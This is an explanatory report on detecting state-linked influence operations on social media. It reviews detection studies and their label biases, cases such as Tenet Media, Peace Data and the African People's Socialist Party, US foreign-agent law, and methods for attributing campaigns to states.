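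They first tried the strict cuts that earlier researchers had used. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random operated account above a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.50. Keeping only the top 0.5% of co-repost links scored 0.55, and keeping the top 20% scored 0.69. The strict cut was meant to protect innocent accounts, but it also misses most of the operated ones.

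No single behavior worked for every country. The next table gives the share of operated accounts that appeared in each network. An account can be flagged only if it also stands out from ordinary users in the network.

| Campaigns from | Same posts | Same links | Same hashtags | Fast reposts | Similar text | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 12% | 32% | 84% |
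| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 71% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 89% | 70% | 11% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 61% | 25% | 22% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 91% | 38% | 61% | 77% | 96% |

An investigator in Whitt's case couldn't rely on the last column. If the accounts only repost, the text, hashtags and links all come from the original author, so the investigator is left mostly with the columns for same posts and fast reposts. Fast reposts covered only 12% of the Chinese accounts.

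Luceri and colleagues then merged the five networks, linking two accounts if any of the five linked them. They ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with many links to others that are also well linked. An account that slightly resembles hundreds of others therefore ranks above one that closely resembles a single partner. This method had an average AUC of 0.83. It needs no labeled examples, though the researchers used the labels to choose its settings. A classifier trained on labeled accounts did better, with an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96.

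Ranking by centrality should help Whitt's neighbors, since five people who resemble only one another would rank low. But it could miss a small operation for the same reason. In an election, it might also rank ordinary party supporters highly, because they share many of the same posts. The precision figure also comes from data in which about 6% of accounts were operated. It would fall sharply where operated accounts are much rarer, as in the invented debate of a million accounts.

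Replies are another way to boost someone. Forty accounts that call Whitt brave under her own post encourage her and make it look to other readers as if she has local support. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) studied groups of accounts that replied together to the same person. They call these replies attacks but explain that the purpose could be to support the person as well as to harass them. One of their classifiers detected whether a tweet was the target of such a campaign, with an AUC of 0.88. Another identified which of the replying accounts took part, with an AUC of 0.97.

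This study is closer to Whitt's situation than the repost studies are, because it starts with the person receiving the attention. The researchers suggest that targeted accounts could serve as sensors. An investigator could watch the replies to people an operation would probably want to encourage, without suspecting those people of anything. But support and harassment may leave different traces, and an overall score doesn't show how well a detector handles support alone. The targets were also often prominent, and a detector that works on a senator's replies might have too little data to work on an account like Whitt's, with ninety followers.

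### Operated accounts and their controls

To find out whether operated accounts behave unusually, researchers need to compare them with control accounts, which are ordinary accounts active on the same topics at the same time. Hamilton 68 had none. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) presents a large public collection that covers 26 campaigns Twitter attributed to 16 state actors and includes more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts.

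The researchers chose control accounts through hashtags. If an operated account used #election on September 10, 2019, they looked for other accounts that had used #election that day and collected up to 100 of each one's posts from that date. The posts could be about anything, which improves on earlier collections that kept only posts on the campaign's topic. Researchers now use the data for other purposes too. For example, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how far operated accounts spread material.

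Seckin and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. An operated account that used no hashtags may have no properly matched control. Popular hashtags bring unusually active people, and sometimes spammers, into the control group. A detector that correctly identifies a group of cryptocurrency spammers as coordinated will be marked wrong, because the spammers are labeled as controls. The collection also has entire timelines for operated accounts, sometimes covering many years, but often only a few days for a control account, so a poorly designed classifier could learn to tell the groups apart by the length of their records.

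Seckin and colleagues counted the accounts that each operation had mentioned, replied to or reposted, and checked how many the control accounts had also interacted with. In the median campaign, the share was 17%. Some of the other 83% must be the operation's own accounts, which ordinary people had little reason to notice. But if any are real people, the data don't show how ordinary users treated them, so investigators can't compare that with how the operation treated them, which is the comparison they would most like to make.

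The campaigns also differ in how much they reposted. Reposts made up 83% of the posts in the Ecuadorian campaign and 70% in the Cuban one, but less than 1% in the Armenian one. An average score across all 26 campaigns therefore combines operations that mainly amplified with operations that hardly did.

Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, point out that several unrelated groups may be active in a conversation at once. Most earlier researchers, they note, assumed there was at most one, and usually assumed a far larger share of operated accounts than occurs in practice. That share varies widely among the labeled campaigns. After later researchers filtered the data, one Russian campaign had 20 operated accounts and 25,550 controls, while the campaign from Egypt and the UAE had 224 and 242.

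### Detectors published in 2026

Newer detectors rely less on accounts sharing the same posts. That makes them useful against operators who vary their material, but researchers haven't directly tested most of them on accounts that boost real people.

Schneider and colleagues classified Reddit users by their sequences of actions. When they replaced a tenth of the recorded actions at random, the score of the simplest version of their method fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%. The Russian accounts followed one action with another within a minute 25.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% for ordinary users, and were also more likely to fall silent for over three days. But the study did not test amplification of real speakers, because Reddit users mainly boost one another by voting and the data contain only posts and comments.

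Ariyarathne and colleagues compared their measure of changing habits with a co-repost detector on 32 Twitter campaigns. Their measure had an average F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.53 for the co-repost detector. The co-repost detector's scores varied widely, with zero in nine campaigns and at least 0.95 in four. Co-sharing seems to be an excellent signal when operators have their accounts repost the same things, and worthless otherwise.

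The test conditions also favored the newer method. Operators ran half the accounts in each sample, a far larger share than in most real debates. The classifier also judged each account after learning from the labels of the others, including the rest of the same campaign, and someone investigating a new operation has no such examples. Some of the 32 campaigns certainly amplified other accounts, but the scores don't distinguish operators who boosted outsiders from those who boosted only their own accounts.

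Another approach is to look at the software that operators use. Tweets used to carry the name of the app that posted them, and Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, examined these names in 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. In one cluster, twelve accounts connected with Russia's Internet Research Agency used five apps to retweet real news organizations (*The Independent*, *Time* and *The Guardian*) alongside invented local outlets such as @TodayPittsburgh. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The operator may have included the real outlets to make the invented ones look respectable. If so, a co-sharing map would show operated accounts boosting *The Guardian* even though it mattered little to the operator.

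The researchers also found 33 apps connected with RoundYearFun, a family of online games. Players had complained that the games used their accounts to post and to follow other accounts without their knowledge. The researchers opened a test account and authorized one of the apps, which then followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four cryptocurrency posts. This was commercial promotion, but a state could use the same method. An account that boosts Whitt might then belong to a real person in Cleveland who authorized a game's app and has never heard of her.

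Shared software is weak evidence of shared control. Russian and Venezuelan accounts appeared in the same cluster because both used Twibble, a commercial tool that posts news feeds automatically.

Pote, Flammini and Menczer then tested whether app names improve detection across the 26 labeled campaigns. In every campaign, at least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts were linked, so they couldn't just rank accounts in a merged network as Luceri and colleagues had. They shuffled the data 1,000 times without changing each account's number of connections, and kept only links stronger than chance would produce. Pacheco and colleagues had proposed this kind of test six years earlier. Pote and colleagues then scored each account by how many kinds of behavior tied it to any one other account.

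The median AUC was 0.56 without app names, hardly better than guessing, and 0.64 with them. Both are well below Luceri and colleagues' 0.83, although the two teams grouped the campaigns differently and used different methods. The scores also reflect detection of operated accounts in general, regardless of whom those accounts were boosting. X has since removed app names from the data it provides, so outside investigators can no longer use them.

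The fourth approach is to look for accounts that repost the same post repeatedly. A user on X can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it in front of followers again. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026, in cascades that began with posts X had classified as Japanese. Repeats occurred in 0.20% of user-post pairs. Among the accounts that had reposted the same post at least three times, 2.4% were responsible for 88% of such cases.

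When groups of these habitual repeaters reposted the same posts, they were mostly promoting Chinese-language commercial spam. By contrast, of about 151,000 repeated posts that matched a list of political terms, 81% had a single repeater, who typically reposted a message for or against some party between three and nine times. Either an operator or an ordinary partisan could do that. The post with the most repeaters (18,874) was a convenience store giveaway that people could enter every day.

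Unlike the other three studies, this one covers all kinds of amplification on a live platform, presumably including that of many sincere political posts. But Toya and colleagues had no list of operated accounts to check their results against, and they accept that they can't tell enthusiasts from manipulators by behavior alone. They also found no sign that extra repeats brought in more readers. Their data include only cascades with at least 1,000 reactions, so a post like Whitt's would appear only after it had already spread widely.

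### Why past takedowns bias detectors toward invented people

For nearly all of these scores, an account counts as operated if Twitter removed it as part of a state-linked operation. Twitter's rules on platform manipulation concerned tactics such as fake accounts, multiple accounts and automation, and Luceri and colleagues note that outsiders don't know exactly how the company identified the accounts it removed. The operators in a detector's training data are therefore those Twitter caught breaking these rules.

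Almost every other account becomes a control, including the commentator with 300,000 followers whom a front company paid to rage about Whitt's bill. He uses the same hashtags as the operated accounts on the same days, but he posts under his own name, and Twitter has no reason to remove him. The training data therefore labels him an ordinary user. It gives the same label to the engineer in Indiana who reposts whatever a foreign government's channels recommend, and to any operated account that Twitter missed. If a classifier flags one of these accounts during training, the flag counts as an error and the classifier adjusts. It gets better at finding invented people but also learns to ignore real ones. Ignoring the engineer is correct, but ignoring the commentator means missing hidden sponsorship.

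The labels can also wrongly attribute a real person's posts to a state, because they apply to an account's whole history. If operators took over someone's account in 2018, that person's holiday posts from 2014 may be labeled as the work of a state.

Methods that need no training avoid only part of this problem, because researchers still use the labels to choose cutoffs and to decide which method to recommend. A method that was good at finding paid commentators would look worse on this data than one that did not flag them.

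Even when the accounts are fake personas, detectors do worse on operations unlike those they were trained on. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on daily networks from ten state-linked campaigns and four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, British members of Parliament, academics and a random set of users. They chose politicians and academics because these groups also coordinate, for example to pass a bill or promote a conference. The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 when it had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, but fell to 0.71 on new campaigns and communities, mainly because it raised more false alarms. They concluded that the method could give human analysts useful evidence but wasn't ready for use at scale.

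Researchers could test the problem of boosted speakers more directly with data they already have. Seckin and colleagues' collection records, in anonymized form, whose post each account reposted. Researchers could select the operated accounts that mostly reposted people outside the operation and calculate each detector's score on those accounts alone. The controls would also need to change. The forty accounts that boosted Whitt, for example, would be best compared with her neighbors and anyone else who reposted her bill that day because theirs had gone up too, rather than with other people who used a hashtag about electricity.

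## Tracing contact, recruitment and payment

An investigator can't tell from a commentator's public feed whether a front company paid him to attack Carol Whitt's bill or he picked the subject himself. The evidence is in his inbox, contract and bank records. The investigator can ask him for these, find one of his colleagues who has seen them, or wait for prosecutors, who can get a warrant.

Those records also help establish what he knew. In the documented cases, people's knowledge ranged from none to a clear understanding that a foreign government was involved.

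| What the speaker knows | Invented example | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody has made contact | Forty operated accounts repost Whitt's bill | Most amplification by reposts |
| A like-minded stranger has made contact | A "mother in the next county" urges Whitt to speak at a hearing | Activists approached by the Internet Research Agency, Washington protest groups in 2018 |
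| A client is paying, under a false identity | A freelancer sells an article about Whitt to a magazine with invented editors | Peace Data's writers |
| The client's story has holes in it | The commentator can find no trace of the investor who is paying him | Tenet Media, where people dispute who noticed what |
| A foreign state is behind the requests | A campaigner stages a protest knowing that a foreign government asked for it | The African People's Socialist Party |

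People can move down this table as they learn more, so an investigator should date each piece of evidence. Evidence that a writer grew suspicious of a client in July doesn't show what the writer knew when accepting the job in May.

### Approaches from supposed fellow activists

In February 2018, US prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, two other Russian companies and 13 Russians over interference in the 2016 election. The indictment, which BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces in full, describes employees who posed as Americans and wrote to real activists for advice or help with events. In June 2016, a member of a Texas grassroots organization told the employees to concentrate on "purple states" such as Colorado, Virginia and Florida, and they adopted the phrase. For rallies in Florida that August, they paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress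 as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

By late August the company had a list of more than 100 Americans it had contacted, with a summary of each person's politics and what the staff had asked them to do. Photographs of the rallies could not have revealed this contact, because the people in them were real Trump supporters. Prosecutors did not accuse any of the Americans of knowing whom they were dealing with. None of the 13 Russians has stood trial, and the Justice Department dropped its charges against two of the companies in March 2020. The agency also courted the left. About 16,000 people signed up on Facebook for an anti-Trump protest in New York that Russians had organized, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026).

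A better documented case of real groups working alongside a false one came two years later. On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts that it considered a coordinated inauthentic network (Facebook, 2018). More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the network had spent about $11,000 on roughly 150 ads. One feminist page, Resisters, was hosting "No Unite the Right 2 – DC," a protest against a white nationalist rally due in Washington in less than two weeks. Facebook said the people behind Resisters had contacted the administrators of five legitimate pages, who became co-hosts and posted details of transportation and meeting places. About 2,600 users had said they were interested, and more than 600 had said they would attend. Facebook deleted the event and notified these users.

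Facebook noticed the Resisters page because an Internet Research Agency account had once shared one of its events. Only Facebook could see that an agency account had also been one of the page's administrators for seven minutes. Facebook still didn't think it had enough evidence to say who ran the network.

The protest was real, whoever ran Resisters. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, an analysis by researchers who worked with Facebook, found no reason to suspect any of the other hosts. The Outline reported that real activists had done most of the planning. Accounts of who had created the event conflicted. Dylan Petrohilos, a local organizer, told DCist that a group called Workers Against Racism had created it, but Gizmodo reported that the group disputed this. Vice reported that a local coalition, Shut It Down DC, said Resisters had created it.

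EFF, a digital rights organization, argued that Facebook should have consulted the real organizers, reportedly 18 local groups, before removing anything. In 2010, Facebook had let an Egyptian protest page stay up after a new administrator replaced one who was using a false name, but it did not offer the Washington groups that option. In Colorlines' *Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page*, an organizer said that removing the event had cut them off from people they had reached through it.

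Interviews with the five co-hosts could have shown how much influence Resisters had over the event. An investigator would want to know who proposed the date, who wrote the description, and whether Resisters ever asked for anything that the others found odd. A false partner that chose the target and the slogan would have had far more influence than one that only promoted the event to its followers.

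The US government's July 2024 statement about Iran and the Gaza protests is much harder to assess. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, said that people tied to Iran's government had posed as activists online, encouraged protests and given protesters money. She added that Americans who protested were expressing their views in good faith, and that those Iran had targeted might not know they were dealing with a foreign government. Haines gave no sums and named no groups or accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether Iran bought a few bus tickets or financed an organization. Her statement is good evidence that some contact took place, but it doesn't show that any particular protest had Iranian help.

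### Work for employers that did not exist

Peace Data, a website that presented itself as an independent news outlet, hired real freelance journalists in 2020, including Americans. Its editors were invented people with computer-generated faces. The site paid the writers modest fees for articles aimed at left-wing readers. That September, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages connected with the site and linked them to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency. About 14,000 accounts had followed the pages.

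The writers knew the name of the publication, the fee and the name on the editor's emails. That is often all a freelancer knows about a legitimate client, so accepting the work is weak evidence of complicity. Investigators can learn more from the editing if a writer kept the original drafts, which could show whether the fake editors had changed an argument or only corrected the punctuation.

*The Case of the Inauthentic Reposting Activists* (Nimmo, François et al., 2020) lists Peace Data among at least three operations aimed at the 2020 US election in which the Internet Research Agency used unwitting accomplices. It examines a network of mostly Instagram accounts that Facebook removed in October 2020 after another FBI tip. People in Mexico and Venezuela ran the accounts, which posted in Spanish and English about Latino identity, feminism and Black Lives Matter. Some of these people said they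 worked for Social CMS, a supposedly Poland-linked firm that did not appear to exist. The most popular account had just over 14,000 followers, and 15 of the 22 Instagram accounts had fewer than 2,000. A few of the memes had appeared in earlier agency operations, but anyone could have copied them, and neither Facebook nor Graphika named a sponsor.

An investigator who calls somebody unwitting should specify what that person did not know. Facebook said that some of the people behind this network appeared to be unwitting, but anyone who ran one of its fictitious American personas from Mexico knew the persona was false, even if they did not know who had ordered it. Peace Data's writers, by contrast, wrote as themselves.

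Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had reported no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024. Ten days later, the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign on TikTok. According to the documents, one user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Other influencers had taken money through a marketing platform to describe an ideal president under a shared hashtag, without naming anyone, and commenters then supplied Georgescu's name. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6.

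Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money behind the hashtag to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. The party had hired an agency to run a campaign and denied that it had meant to help Georgescu. Someone may have hijacked the campaign, or the script may have been so vague that another candidate's supporters could take it over. An investigator who concluded from Moscow's approval of the result that Moscow had paid the influencers would have been wrong.

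The finding didn't clear everyone else. In March 2025, Romanian prosecutors detained Bogdan Peșchir, the man they identified as the source of the $381,000, on suspicion of corrupting voters. When they announced charges against Georgescu that September, they also described a wider Russian influence campaign.

### Tenet Media

The commentators at Tenet Media already had large audiences and strong opinions. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024) alleges that the Russian state broadcaster RT secretly funded and directed the Tennessee company through the two defendants, both RT employees. One commentator's contract provided $400,000 a month, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, for four videos a week. Another's provided $100,000 for each weekly video.

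Between October 2023 and August 2024, Tenet received about $9.7 million from abroad, nearly 90% of all the money paid into its account. It passed about $8.7 million to the production companies of three commentators. Tenet's nearly 2,000 videos drew more than 16 million views on YouTube, so the foreign money came to about 60 cents per YouTube view. Tenet's cofounder Lauren Chen had warned at the start that advertising was unlikely to cover the pay the two best-known commentators wanted, but the supposed investor told her to go ahead.

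Prosecutors say the company deceived those two commentators by telling them the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a banker who did not exist. One of them insisted on seeing a profile of Grigoriann before proceeding, and he received a page describing an "accomplished finance professional." He complained about its reference to social justice, a phrase he apparently considered too left-wing, but later signed.

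St. Denis (2026) reported in *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* that all six commentators have said they did not know about the Russian money. One of them, Dave Rubin, wrote that he "knew absolutely nothing about any of this fraudulent activity." Prosecutors did not accuse any of the six of knowing. A huge fee from an investor with no public history was a good reason to ask more questions, but rich people sometimes lose money on political media, so the fee alone can't show that a commentator suspected a government.

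The evidence about Chen and her husband and cofounder, Liam Donovan, is stronger. Both had worked for RT, and in private messages from that time they called RT "the Russians." In May 2023, Chen wrote to Donovan that she would ask "the russians" about hiring a producer. Two days later, she told the producer that she was waiting for "the investors" to approve the job. The two messages strongly suggest that she thought the investors were Russian. Yet a month earlier, she had called them "french" in a private message to Donovan. A defense lawyer would point to that message, and would add that she could have known the investors were Russian without knowing they were RT.

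RT's employees also asked for particular content. In the first half of 2024, Elena Afanasyeva, using false names, sent Tenet's staff about 841 video clips, which they routinely posted. If Tenet posted every clip, and its total of nearly 2,000 videos includes them, RT chose roughly two-fifths of what Tenet published. One clip showed an American commentator admiring a Russian grocery store. A producer objected that posting it "just feels like overt shilling," then posted it anyway. After terrorists attacked a Moscow concert hall, Afanasyeva asked for a video suggesting that Ukraine and the United States were responsible. Chen found a commentator who was "happy to cover it."

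These requests are better evidence of influence than most of Tenet's output, which Columbia Journalism Review found matched what many of the commentators were already saying. Chen said after the raid on her home that the content was "solely the product of our creators' sincerely held beliefs." That could be true of most of the videos, but it doesn't establish who paid for them or who chose the clips.

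In June 2026, Columbia Journalism Review described the case as open but paralyzed. The two RT employees charged with conspiring to violate foreign-agent law and to launder money have not appeared in court. Prosecutors never charged Chen or Donovan, who left the United States and returned in December 2025. Former prosecutors could only guess why the couple had not been charged. Some thought the evidence might have been too weak, and another wondered whether Chen had received immunity in exchange for other information.

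### The African People's Socialist Party

The leaders of the African People's Socialist Party, a Black liberation group based in St. Petersburg, Florida, knew much more about their Russian contact, Aleksandr Ionov. He ran the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia and reported to officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. Chief Judge William Pryor (2026) described what Ionov gave and what he asked for in *United States of America versus Augustus C. Romain, Jr*.

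In 2015, Ionov paid for the party's chairman, Omali Yeshitela, to visit Moscow twice. He donated $500, then pledged $12,000 for a four-city protest tour, of which he sent $7,000. The cash totaled $7,500, less than a tenth of what one Tenet commentator charged for a single video. Ionov also wanted the party to write a petition to the United Nations accusing the United States of genocide against African people. He explained that his own organization could do no more than support the petition because "we're not exactly black to demand it for ourselves."

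Ionov and his colleagues later asked for a statement supporting Russia's Olympic team, a video congratulating the Russian-backed Donetsk People's Republic, and public support for Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The party obliged each time. When Ionov asked for protests against Meta, the party scheduled two. He also asked Augustus Romain, a former party member who had founded his own group, to protest against Meta, and sent him banners to print.

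After returning from Moscow, Yeshitela told members it was clear that Ionov's organization was an "instrument of Russian government," and added, "This does not disturb us." FBI agents found the correspondence in both sides' iCloud accounts. Ionov's messages indicated that an FSB officer had supplied the money he sent to the party.

In September 2024, a jury convicted Yeshitela, two other party members and Romain of conspiring to act as Russian agents without notifying the attorney general. It acquitted the three party members of actually acting as such agents, a charge Romain did not face. The judge sentenced Romain to 60 months' probation and the others to 36.

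The two verdicts are legally consistent, because people can be guilty of conspiracy if they agree to commit a crime and some step is taken toward it, even if the crime never happens. *Fed court to decide landmark First Amendment case* (The Burning Spear, 2026) gives the defendants' view that the verdicts contradicted each other. Only the jurors know what they thought was missing from the completed offense.

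The defendants' lawyers argued that the party had only done what it had advocated for decades, Capital B reported. *Political activists seek landmark free-speech ruling in novel case* (Manins, 2026) reports that the judges questioned the prosecution at the appeal hearing in July 2026. The judges still upheld all four convictions on August 5. Ionov and the two FSB officers charged with him remain at large.

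The Militant's *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026) called the ruling a blow to constitutional rights. It also named the wrong law, an easy mistake because the United States has two overlapping laws on foreign agents.

### What US law requires beyond agreement

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, underlies the Tenet charges. The party members' case concerned section 951 of the federal criminal code.

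| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent acts for | A foreign government, company or individual, among others | A foreign government or official |
| Required connection | Acting at the foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control | Agreeing to operate subject to its direction or control |
| Acts covered | Certain activities, including political work, publicity and handing out money | Almost any act, with an exception for legal commercial transactions |
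| The agent's duty | Register publicly and label material | Notify the attorney general before acting |
| State of mind, for a criminal case | Willful failure to register | No need to know about the duty to notify |

Neither law forbids people from agreeing with a foreign state, or from speaking for one after giving the required notice. Pryor rejected the free-speech argument on this ground. He reasoned that Section 951 applies regardless of what the agent says, and that an agent who has notified the attorney general may express any view on any subject.

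The engineer in Indiana is therefore not an agent just because he reposts what a foreign government recommends. He agrees with the government's opinions but hasn't agreed to act for it. Whitt isn't an agent either if she speaks at a hearing because a supposed neighbor encouraged her, since she doesn't know that a government is involved. Whether the paid commentator is an agent depends on what he knew about the front company and what he agreed to do for it. A foreign donation doesn't by itself make the recipient an agent, and this applies to critics of AI who are accused of taking foreign money.

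Sincerity makes foreign direction harder to prove. If a commentator had praised the utility for years and began attacking it the week a foreign payment arrived, the change would be evidence. If he had always attacked it, there would be no such change, and prosecutors would need messages or witnesses to show that he was also following someone's directions.

The party members argued that they were allies and not agents, because they had been willing to do what Ionov asked only since they already shared his views. Pryor answered that shared ideology could be their motive for accepting Ionov's direction. He also read "direction" as looser than "control" and closer to guidance. On that reading, prosecutors don't have to show that Ionov could give orders as an employer would.

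This standard is worrying for activists because allies guide one another all the time. A coalition partner who suggests a date for a march and then asks for photographs behaves much as Ionov did. The distinction has to rest on the partner being a foreign government, and on evidence that the activists had agreed to follow its lead rather than judge each proposal for themselves. Refusals would be useful evidence of independent judgment. Pryor stressed that the party had consistently met Ionov's requests, and a group that had turned down half of them would have had a much better argument.

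On appeal, the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the government and ask whether a reasonable jury could have convicted. Pryor accepted that the court could not adopt the defendants' interpretation "even if it is permissible." So his ruling also doesn't mean the judges thought agency was the best explanation of the evidence.

FARA's wording is broader still in one respect, because it covers acting at a foreign principal's "request." In 1982, a federal appeals court in New York placed a request somewhere between a command and a plea, in a case about an Irish American group that raised money for republicans in Northern Ireland. But in a criminal FARA case, prosecutors must also prove willfulness, which may help explain why nobody charged Tenet's founders.

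In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under either law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so an investigator can't take the absence of charges as a sign that a payment was innocent. Both laws remain in force, and the government later defended the party members' convictions.

### Following the trail from the speaker's inbox

If an investigator hears a rumor about the commentator who raged about Whitt's bill, the commentator's own records are the best place to start. He may be willing to share them if he feels that someone has tricked him.

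1. **Interview him before contacting the client.** A warned operator can delete accounts and close companies. When US prosecutors announced their charges against him, Ionov told his FSB contact to "trash the phones." The investigator should ask who made the first approach, what the client wanted, and what the commentator refused to do. Original emails are better than screenshots because they may contain routing information.

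2. **Check that the client exists outside the correspondence.** Chen searched for Eduard Grigoriann's name together with that of the bank where he had supposedly worked. The same searches in August 2024 found no such person, and the bank's American affiliate had no record of employing him. His representatives also repeatedly misspelled his surname.

3. **Compare the contract with the payments.** Tenet's contract was with a British company that had no website. None of the 30 transfers into its American account came from that company. They came from seven others, in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and the three Turkish companies shared one address. The note on a transfer of $318,800 described it as a payment for iPhones. Businesses do sometimes pay through affiliates, but a media company that has sold no telephones should be able to explain an invoice for them.

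4. **Look for slips about place and time.** "Grigoriann," who was supposed to be in Paris, joined a 5 p.m. video call an hour early, at 3:58 p.m. Paris time. It was 4:58 p.m. in Moscow. That suggests he wasn't in Paris, but it was also 4:58 p.m. in Kyiv and Istanbul. Prosecutors had better evidence for Moscow. Someone had used one Moscow internet address to log in to both Afanasyeva's personal email and the account of an invented Tenet editor.

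5. **Put the requests and the videos on one timeline.** If the commentator had covered electricity bills every winter for five years, the payment may have changed little. If he had never mentioned them before the front company wrote to him, it probably chose his subject. The investigator should also look at what he left out, because a sponsor can pay for silence about a topic too.

6. **Find out whom the contact answered to.** Ionov's colleagues asked the party where its protests had taken place and how many people had come. Yeshitela inferred that Ionov had to justify the money to somebody. Charitable foundations ask their grantees for the same details, though, so the questions alone were not suspicious. What connected them to the FSB was the other half of the correspondence, in which Ionov passed news of the party's work to his handlers.

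A reporter can do much of this with the commentator's help, but bank records and login addresses usually require a court order or a company's cooperation. Without them, the investigator may be able to show that the client was fake without learning who was behind it.

The commentator's denial is weak evidence, since he would say he didn't know even if he did. What he wrote before anyone began asking questions is more useful. If he had emailed his producer in March to ask who these people really were, the email would show that he had doubts, and the producer's reply might show what he did about them.

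## Attributing the amplification to a state

Suppose an investigator has shown that the forty accounts boosting Carol Whitt's electricity bill are coordinated and fake. Whether China is behind them depends on five claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts act together | Shared obscure posts, matching schedules, common devices, text from one batch of prompts | Outside researchers, platforms, AI companies |
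| People in a given country run them | Login addresses, app-store region, keyboard slips, silence during a national outage | Platforms, and researchers for the slips and silences |
| A given organization employs those people | Reused servers, work reports, staff records | Platforms, AI companies, governments, former employees |
| The organization works for a given client | Contracts, invoices, payments | Banks, platforms that sold ads, governments |
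| A state directed the work | Orders, lists of targets, officials' corrections | Governments, through intercepts and seized records |

Uncertainty accumulates across these claims. An analyst who is 90% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But one good document can sometimes settle several claims at once. For example, the messages between Aleksandr Ionov and his FSB handlers were evidence of state direction that a map of accounts could not have provided.

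The operators may also be in a different country from their sponsor. For example, the people in Mexico and Venezuela who ran the Instagram accounts about Latino identity may have been working for someone in Russia.

Usually no single investigator sees all the evidence. DiResta points out that login and device data could make Twitter confident that a network operated from China without showing who ran it or whether the government directed it. Outside researchers had less data about each account but could follow the network onto other platforms.

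AI companies see another kind of evidence. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, an operator used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to be in different parts of the world then posted them. Neither platform could have seen that the comments came from one batch. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users who hid their location with VPNs but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which suggests they had an employer. But an operator who only reposts Whitt's bill doesn't need a chatbot, so an AI company might have nothing to find.

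### Frameworks and confidence terms

The most detailed public framework comes from *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from NATO's strategic communications center and its Ukrainian counterpart. It sorts evidence into technical (domains, addresses, payments), behavioral (how accounts post and spread material) and contextual (themes, timing, who benefits). Each type can come from open, proprietary or classified sources. Analysts also have to consider whether naming someone is legal and proportionate.

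For the last claim in the chain, Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks:

- **State-ignored:** the government knows about the operation and does nothing.
- **State-encouraged:** others control it, and the government encourages them as a matter of policy.
- **State-shaped:** others control it with some state support, such as informal coordination with officials.
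- **State-coordinated:** the government coordinates the operators and helps them, often covertly.
- **State-ordered:** proxies carry it out on the government's behalf.
- **State-executed or state-integrated:** the government controls it directly, using its own staff and resources.

The scale also includes a category for officials who act without their government's approval. It is useful because "linked to the Chinese state" could refer to almost any category on it.

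Confidence terms grade the evidence for a judgment, but they are easily confused with words such as "likely", which give the odds. Someone can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) follows American intelligence practice in defining three levels. High confidence means that good information allows a solid judgment, though it could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support a solid judgment.

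Smith and colleagues put both kinds of terms on a single scale from 0 to 100. Their comparison table places "high confidence" at 60 to 79 and "very high confidence" at 80 to 100, but their worked example calls 80% or more "high." They rightly say that analysts should define each grade. Without a definition, a reader can't tell what number "high confidence" stands for.

Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) give an example of careful public attribution in *We Say You Want a Revolution*. Working with Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, they studied more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged people to overthrow Iran's government. They had high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain. All were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025.

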